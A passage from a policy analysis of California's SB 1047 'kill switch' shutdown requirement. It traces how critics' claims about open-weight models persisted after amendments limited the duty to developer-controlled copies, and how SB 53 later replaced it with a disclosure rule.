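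Epoch AI's data up to May 2026 has no compute estimates for several other open-weight models from that year, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5. Based on the published figures, one open-weight model would probably have been covered, if xAI kept its promise, and it is unclear whether some others would have been.

Lee could easily imagine Meta's next generation of models exceeding 10^26 operations. Epoch's preliminary estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training in mid-2025, was only 5.2 × 10^25. In April 2026, Meta released a newer model, Muse Spark, through hosted access only. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year and a half earlier, so companies evidently have other reasons to keep their weights private.

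Lee also raised the opposite possibility, that developers would learn to build powerful models so cheaply that the bill would hardly apply to anyone. This is closer to what happened with open-weight models. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests of ability, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Training Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices. Its developer, Moonshot, could have published it without meeting any of the bill's conditions for release.

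## Why the "kill switch" claim continued after the corrections

From 19 August 2024, SB 1047's definition of "full shutdown" excluded copies that no developer controlled. People still cited the "kill switch" as a threat to open-weight AI after that date, a few of them after the veto. Whether a critic was repeating an error depends on when they wrote. For the 60 days between the amendments of 20 June and 19 August, the words "controlled by a developer" limited which derivatives a developer had to be able to stop, but they did not apply to the phrase "a covered model". Critics who wrote during those 60 days, including in the two best-known attacks on the requirement, were responding to a text that had a real gap.

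### Li, Lofgren and Wiener's reply

On 6 August, Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that every model above a certain size would have to include a "kill switch", which she described as a way to shut the program down whenever necessary (Li, 2024). She argued that developers would be much more hesitant to write code and work together if they worried that the programs they download and build on might be deleted. She predicted that this would "devastate the open-source community" and also discourage students and academic researchers, who depend on open models and have far less data and computing power than the big companies.

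Brookings attributes a different argument to Li, that developers could never comply because they can't control a model after release. In her Fortune article, Li instead assumes the switch would work and fears that a developer would use it on people who had built things with its model. The two objections rest on contradictory assumptions about whether a developer can shut down copies of its model on other people's computers. Li may have made the first argument elsewhere, but it isn't in the Fortune article.

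The argument she did make is the weaker of the two. It holds only if the requirement covered downloaded copies, which was arguable in early August, and if developers could build a switch that people with those copies couldn't remove, which no one knows how to do. Her word "deleted" is also puzzling, since a full shutdown only meant that a model stopped running. She may have been thinking of the court-ordered deletion that the July text allowed, though an order against the developer would not have applied to other people's files.

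A day later, on 7 August, the California Chamber of Commerce publicized Li's warning in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. The same day, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made two separate points about open models in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Her first point was about liability. Small companies can use advanced models because bigger companies release them, and she thought the bigger companies would stop if the law held them responsible for other people's misuse. Her second point was that the kill switch would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build a product on a system if the developer could "pull the plug at any time". She didn't claim that the kill switch would stop companies from releasing models.

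But many entrepreneurs already build products on hosted models, which the developer can withdraw when its contracts allow. Lofgren's worry would be new only for downloaded models, which appeal to people partly because nobody can take them away. So her objection, like Li's, holds only if the shutdown requirement covers copies the developer no longer controls. Lofgren conceded that the dangers of open models might justify such a precaution, but she thought the evidence was against it. She cited a recent report from a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now.

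Wiener replied on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), calling Lofgren's description inaccurate and the name "kill switch" a mistake. He wrote that developers had to be able to shut down a model only while it was in their possession, and that the bill "is clear" that this responsibility ends once it leaves their possession, for example when they open-source it.

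Wiener was probably right about what a court would have decided, but the bill was not clear. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out the missing limit nine days before his letter to Lofgren. His letter also referred to possession, but the bill referred to control. Eight days after the letter, the amended bill added the limit he had told Lofgren was already there.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also corrected Li, in an open letter titled *Dear Fei-Fei*. He was more careful than Wiener, saying that the shutdown requirement did not apply to open-source models outside the original developer's control "as I understand the latest version of the bill".

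Li's article spread further than the replies to it. On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom recommending a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, issued her own statement against the bill. Both documents cited Li prominently, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. The following week Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the House members in *Setting the Record Straight*, writing that the shutdown requirement covered only models "within the control of the original developer". The amended text appeared that same week, so the sponsors' usual answer had finally become accurate for the whole definition.

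### What opponents argued after 19 August

The shutdown argument is nearly absent from opponents' last appeals to the Assembly and to Newsom, which suggests that they had largely stopped using it.

Lofgren herself dropped the kill switch claim. On 19 August, she and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly without mentioning kill switches. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledge that the amendments had improved the bill, but maintain that it would still push developers towards keeping their best models closed. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, quotes Lofgren's list of the "core concerns" that remained after the amendments: the lack of evidence for the bill, liability for downstream use, arbitrary thresholds, and the state's involvement in matters that she thought belonged to the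 federal government.

Five more appeals came from business groups and from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI:

- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024);
- the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which it issued with a coalition of other organizations;
- a joint letter from eight organizations, including NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies;
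- Ng's article, TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024);
- a letter from two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Opponent | Main objection concerning released or open models | Does it say that a switch must reach released copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, after the amendments | NetChoice and others | Developers can't control what users do | No |
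| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo | The bill favours closed development | No |
| 22 August | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Open-source AI changes too much for developers to comply | No, but it cites Lofgren's letter of 7 August |
| 23 August | California Chamber of Commerce | Liability for models that others build | No |
| 29 August | Ng in TIME | Compliance costs | No |
| 30 August | SIIA and CTA | Developers would have to foresee every misuse | No |

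SIIA and CTA came closest to calling the bill a ban. They wrote that it would "effectively prohibit developers from releasing adaptable AI models", but their reason was the threat of legal liability for misuse, not the shutdown requirement.

The California Chamber of Commerce was the only one of these still attacking the "kill switch" by name, but its complaint had changed. In April it had cited both shutdown and liability as reasons developers couldn't open-source their models. In its August alert, it discussed only liability under a heading about "foreclosing open-sourcing large models." It put the kill switch under another heading, next to the rule that cloud companies must identify their customers. The Chamber argued that these obligations would violate customers' privacy and security and drive them away from American cloud providers, which is unrelated to whether a developer can recall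 published weights.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, repeated the old claim most clearly in *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, a Stanford Law School interview from before Newsom's decision. He said that the bill would be particularly hard on open-source developers, because they would find it "essentially impossible" to keep track of other people's changes to their code or to ensure that an "off switch" works. This is a problem only if the switch has to work on copies that other people have changed, and by September the definition excluded any such copy that the developer didn't control.

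Lemley may partly have been passing on technology leaders' views, because the interviewer had asked him what worried them. He also knew that the bill's authors had changed it to reduce the harm to open source, though he still expected compliance to be a significant burden. His account of the bill is imprecise in other places. He says companies would have had to evaluate "all AI projects" for catastrophic risks, and gives an AI that writes poetry as an example of overkill. But the bill would have covered a poetry model only if it met the computing and cost thresholds.

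A second example, the column *California's AI Act Vetoed*, appeared after the veto in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. It retells Lofgren's August objection but mentions neither Wiener's reply nor the legislature's later amendment, which removed the basis for the claim. It also makes the claim more specific. Lofgren had referred to ecosystems around "AI models" in a paragraph on open source, but the column describes the requirement as undermining ecosystems around "open models".

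These are only two examples, and there were surely others, because much of this argument took place on social media and in private meetings. But the strict claim, that developers had to be able to shut down released copies, seems to have largely disappeared from the formal case against the bill within days of the August text. The name "kill switch" lasted, as did short descriptions of the requirement that left out its limit.

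### The veto message

Newsom had been hearing about the kill switch from members of Congress and the press for weeks, but his veto message doesn't mention it, or open-source or open-weight models. He objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered the largest and most expensive ones, though smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He worried that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security".

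He also warned against curtailing innovation, which could include harming open models, and he may have had reasons he left out. But nothing in the message suggests that he rejected the bill because of the shutdown requirement. He agreed that California needed safety protocols and "proactive guardrails".

Lofgren gave no such reason when she welcomed the veto. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she says that rules about AI risk should be based on empirical data and come from the federal government.

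Newsom then chose Li as one of three leaders of a working group on frontier AI policy. He evidently valued her judgement, but we can't infer from the appointment what he thought of her argument about the kill switch.

### Old wording and short summaries

The simplest explanation for why people kept repeating the claim is that they relied on outdated descriptions of the bill. The bill went through ten amended versions in seven months, so a summary could be accurate when written and wrong a few weeks later.

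The California Chamber of Commerce seems to have reused an old phrase in its floor alert, even though the alert also discusses the latest amendments. The Chamber wrote that the developer must implement a kill switch to enact a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The quoted phrase came from the 5 June version of a separate duty on cloud companies, and the text of that duty had already changed by July.

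Citations also kept old claims in circulation. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that it shared many of Lofgren's concerns and cited her letter of 7 August, although she had since written another that didn't mention kill switches. Communications of the ACM published the same objection for readers who had probably never seen the bill.

A short summary could mislead even if it was accurate. California bills begin with an official digest, and SB 1047's digest referred to "a full shutdown, as defined". A lawyer would know to look further down for the definition, which limited the shutdown to models that a developer controls. A reader who stopped at the digest would not have learned of that limit.

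Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* shows how the claim could continue. It quotes a requirement to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", followed by an ellipsis. The quotation appears to come from the bill's digest, with "as defined" cut out. The quoted words are correct, but the reader can't tell that the phrase has a special meaning.

Some accounts of the bill mentioned that the shutdown requirement was limited to models the developer controlled, and others left this out. Michigan Public (2024) wrote that the bill would have made companies enable a "kill switch" in case their systems "were misused or went rogue", and didn't mention the limit. The Los Angeles Times, on the same day, referred to models that firms "directly control". Earlier in September, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy research institute, had noted that amendments limited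 key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

Michigan Public didn't report that the switch would reach downloaded models, but it left out the limit that excluded them. Someone who had already heard that the bill would kill open source could therefore read the report without finding anything to correct that impression. Any estimate of how many readers did so would be a guess.

Even the committee that wrote the limit later left it out. In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized SB 1047 as requiring the ability to carry out a "system-wide shutdown if the model proved dangerous". The same committee had narrowed the definition in June 2024 and reassured the open source community. It dropped the limit while condensing a long bill into a few paragraphs, presumably with no intention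 of reviving the critics' claim.

### A correction in two stages

The legislature fixed the definition in two steps. After only the first, Wiener described it as fixed in his July letter and again in his August reply to Lofgren. In May, he had similarly described a limit that the definition did not yet state.

Wiener's July letter claimed more than the June text supported, which plausibly damaged his credibility with critics. A lawyer who had compared the two would have had little reason to check again when the sponsors repeated the assurance in late August, although this time the text had changed. There is no direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way, and Andreessen Horowitz, the critic most likely to have done so, had read the text closely enough to find the gap in the first place.

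Supporters also did little to announce the second step. Calvin's overview of the August amendments leaves it out, and Gandhi's letter mentions the limit as a feature of the bill without saying it was new. This is understandable, because advertising the change would have meant admitting that the earlier text needed it. But a critic who read both documents would not have learned that the definition had just changed.

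Brookings did explain the change on 27 September, two days before the veto. It treated Li fairly, finding it "more ambiguous" whether her claim misrepresented the bill, given what the June text said about "a covered model".

The two-stage correction explains the confusion in July and August better than it explains what came later. Lemley knew the bill had been changed to help open source, but thought the changes didn't go far enough. He may have been thinking of the June amendment, the fine-tuning thresholds, or no particular change.

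### What the words "kill switch" suggest

Treadmills and boats with outboard motors have kill switches, which stay with the machine when it is sold. Somebody who hears that an AI model must have a kill switch will naturally picture a component inside the model, and therefore inside every downloaded copy.

The verbs people used suggest a switch built into the model. Li wrote that models must "include" a kill switch, and Lofgren that developers would have to "add" kill switches to their systems. The column in Communications of the ACM describes "installing" one before training, and in Stanford Law School's interview, companies "code in" an off switch. The bill required developers to implement a shutdown capability, which belongs to the company and isn't transferred with the model file.

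The widespread use of this language is well documented. Its effect on what people believed is an inference, but a plausible one because it explains three separate worries. Li worried that someone would delete the programs that developers had downloaded, Lemley worried about people changing the code, and Andreessen Horowitz worried about hackers finding the switch. All three worries make sense if the switch is a device inside the model, but very little sense if it is a company's ability to turn off its own servers.

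It would be unfair to blame the critics for the term "kill switch". The Senate Judiciary Committee had used it in April to explain the requirement, and Brookings used it in September while stating the limit correctly. Wiener objected to it in his letter to Lofgren, but his own phrase, "emergency shutdown provision", was less catchy and unlikely to spread, though more accurate.

The term "kill switch" also made the correction harder to understand. The bill had no general rule about what models must contain, and open-weight developers would have had the same duty over their own copies as every other developer. But "the kill switch doesn't apply to open-source models" sounds as if the legislature had exempted them from such a rule.

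### A worry about liability, attached to the wrong clause

Many people who objected to the kill switch had a better reason to worry about open models, namely the duty to take reasonable care over what others might do with published weights. Lofgren's two letters show the connection most clearly. In the first, she discusses liability and the kill switch in the same paragraph, linking them with "further". In the second, she doesn't mention the kill switch but still concludes that the bill would be bad for open-source AI.

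Corrections had so little effect on people's overall view of the bill partly because opponents had other objections to it. Wiener's reply to Lofgren has a section on the kill switch but none on liability for downstream misuse, which was her reason for expecting open releases to stop. Even if she accepted his whole answer about shutdown, she could reasonably have kept opposing the bill. To an outsider, an opponent who says "this will hurt open source" both before and after a correction may seem to have ignored it.

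Concern about liability explains less about why anyone would repeat the shutdown claim. If liability was their real objection, opponents could drop the weaker argument without hurting their case, and most of those who wrote in late August did. Lemley's answer is an exception. He begins with the difficulty of tracking what strangers do to published code, which was a fair point about the duties of care and traceability, but then applies it to the off switch, where it was irrelevant.

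### The interests of both sides

Some of the bill's supporters blamed dishonesty. After the veto, *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, accused the campaign against SB 1047 of relying on "outright lies", named Andreessen Horowitz as its leader, and included Li's statement about the open-source community among the false claims. Lovely points out that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited her article mentioned this.

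Readers should have been told about that connection. It gave Li a possible reason to oppose the bill, but it is not evidence that she knew her description was wrong. "False" is too strong a word for her description of which models the requirement covered, because on 6 August the bill's text said "a covered model" without any limit. Her prediction of devastation is harder to defend, because she gave no argument for it beyond the fear of deletion.

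Opponents' interests also do not explain well what happened after 19 August. The trade associations stopped claiming that the bill outlawed open models by imposing an impossible duty, and argued instead about liability, costs and national competitiveness. If they had been willing to say anything that might defeat the bill, that claim would have been one of their best arguments, since few voters or legislators would have checked the definition. They seem to have noticed which objections the amendments had answered, though they still exaggerated. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, wrote that developers would be "automatically liable" for harm from products that others built with their models, when the bill's standard was reasonable care.

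The sponsors also wanted the bill to pass, and it suited them to describe the shutdown requirement as having always been limited and its critics as careless or dishonest. This may be why Wiener kept calling the text clear instead of saying that it had a gap and that he would close it. But he may have overlooked the gap because he knew what he meant to write. He said in July that he had always intended the limit, and his May letter supports this. This explanation is as likely as tactics, and it is impossible to tell from the letters which is correct.

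The interests of the bill's opponents probably explain how far the claim spread better than they explain why anybody believed it. The California Chamber of Commerce had a reason to publicize Li's article within a day, and members of Congress who already opposed the bill had a reason to cite it. No opponent had a comparable reason to publicize Marcus's letter.

### How SB 53 dealt with shutdown

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, avoided the problem by relying mostly on transparency. The working group that Li led with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment published its final report in June 2025, and the bill was meant to put its recommendations into law. Large developers would have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the bill would not specify which precautions to take.

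The text of 8 July 2025 already distinguished between what a developer still holds and what it has released. It required a developer to describe its cybersecurity for "unreleased model weights", and to describe its plan for responding to safety incidents only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". The legislature had added similar limits to SB 1047 one at a time, after complaints.

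At a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a further amendment, which Wiener had agreed to. It would require developers to disclose whether they could carry out a full shutdown of a model in a critical incident. The committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only". It also explained that developers do not control open-weight models, which "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance", so the requirement would apply only to developers that retained control.

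The three-step argument against SB 1047 would not apply to a rule like this, because a company that can't shut down its model could comply by saying so. Customers and regulators would still learn which companies had kept the ability to shut their models down.

The committee's explanation, like Wiener's letters, is slightly too simple because it treats a model as either under control or not. A company that publishes its weights usually also runs the model on its own servers, and it can shut down those copies but not copies running elsewhere. Such a developer would have had to decide what to disclose, and explaining this difference would have been the most informative answer.

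The committee's comparison of the two bills could also revive the old misunderstanding. The committee says that open-weight models can't be shut down, that SB 53's requirement therefore applies only where the developer has control, and then that "unlike SB 1047, however", the new bill doesn't mandate the ability to perform a shutdown. The contrast is correct, because SB 1047 did mandate that ability and SB 53 would not have. But a reader unfamiliar with SB 1047 could easily conclude that it had imposed the mandate on open-weight models as well.

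SB 53 had opponents, including the Chamber of Progress, which had fought SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it. But it would have been hard to argue that the bill required the impossible when the duty was to answer a question truthfully.

By July 2025, New York's legislature had passed its own bill on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and the California committee compared it with SB 53. Both bills required a safety protocol and reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's also required independent audits, as SB 1047 had. The committee mentioned no shutdown duty in the RAISE Act, which suggests that there was none, though it was describing only the main differences. Both bills changed further before becoming law,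 so the committee's account is a guide to how legislators were approaching shutdown at the time, not to developers' current duties.
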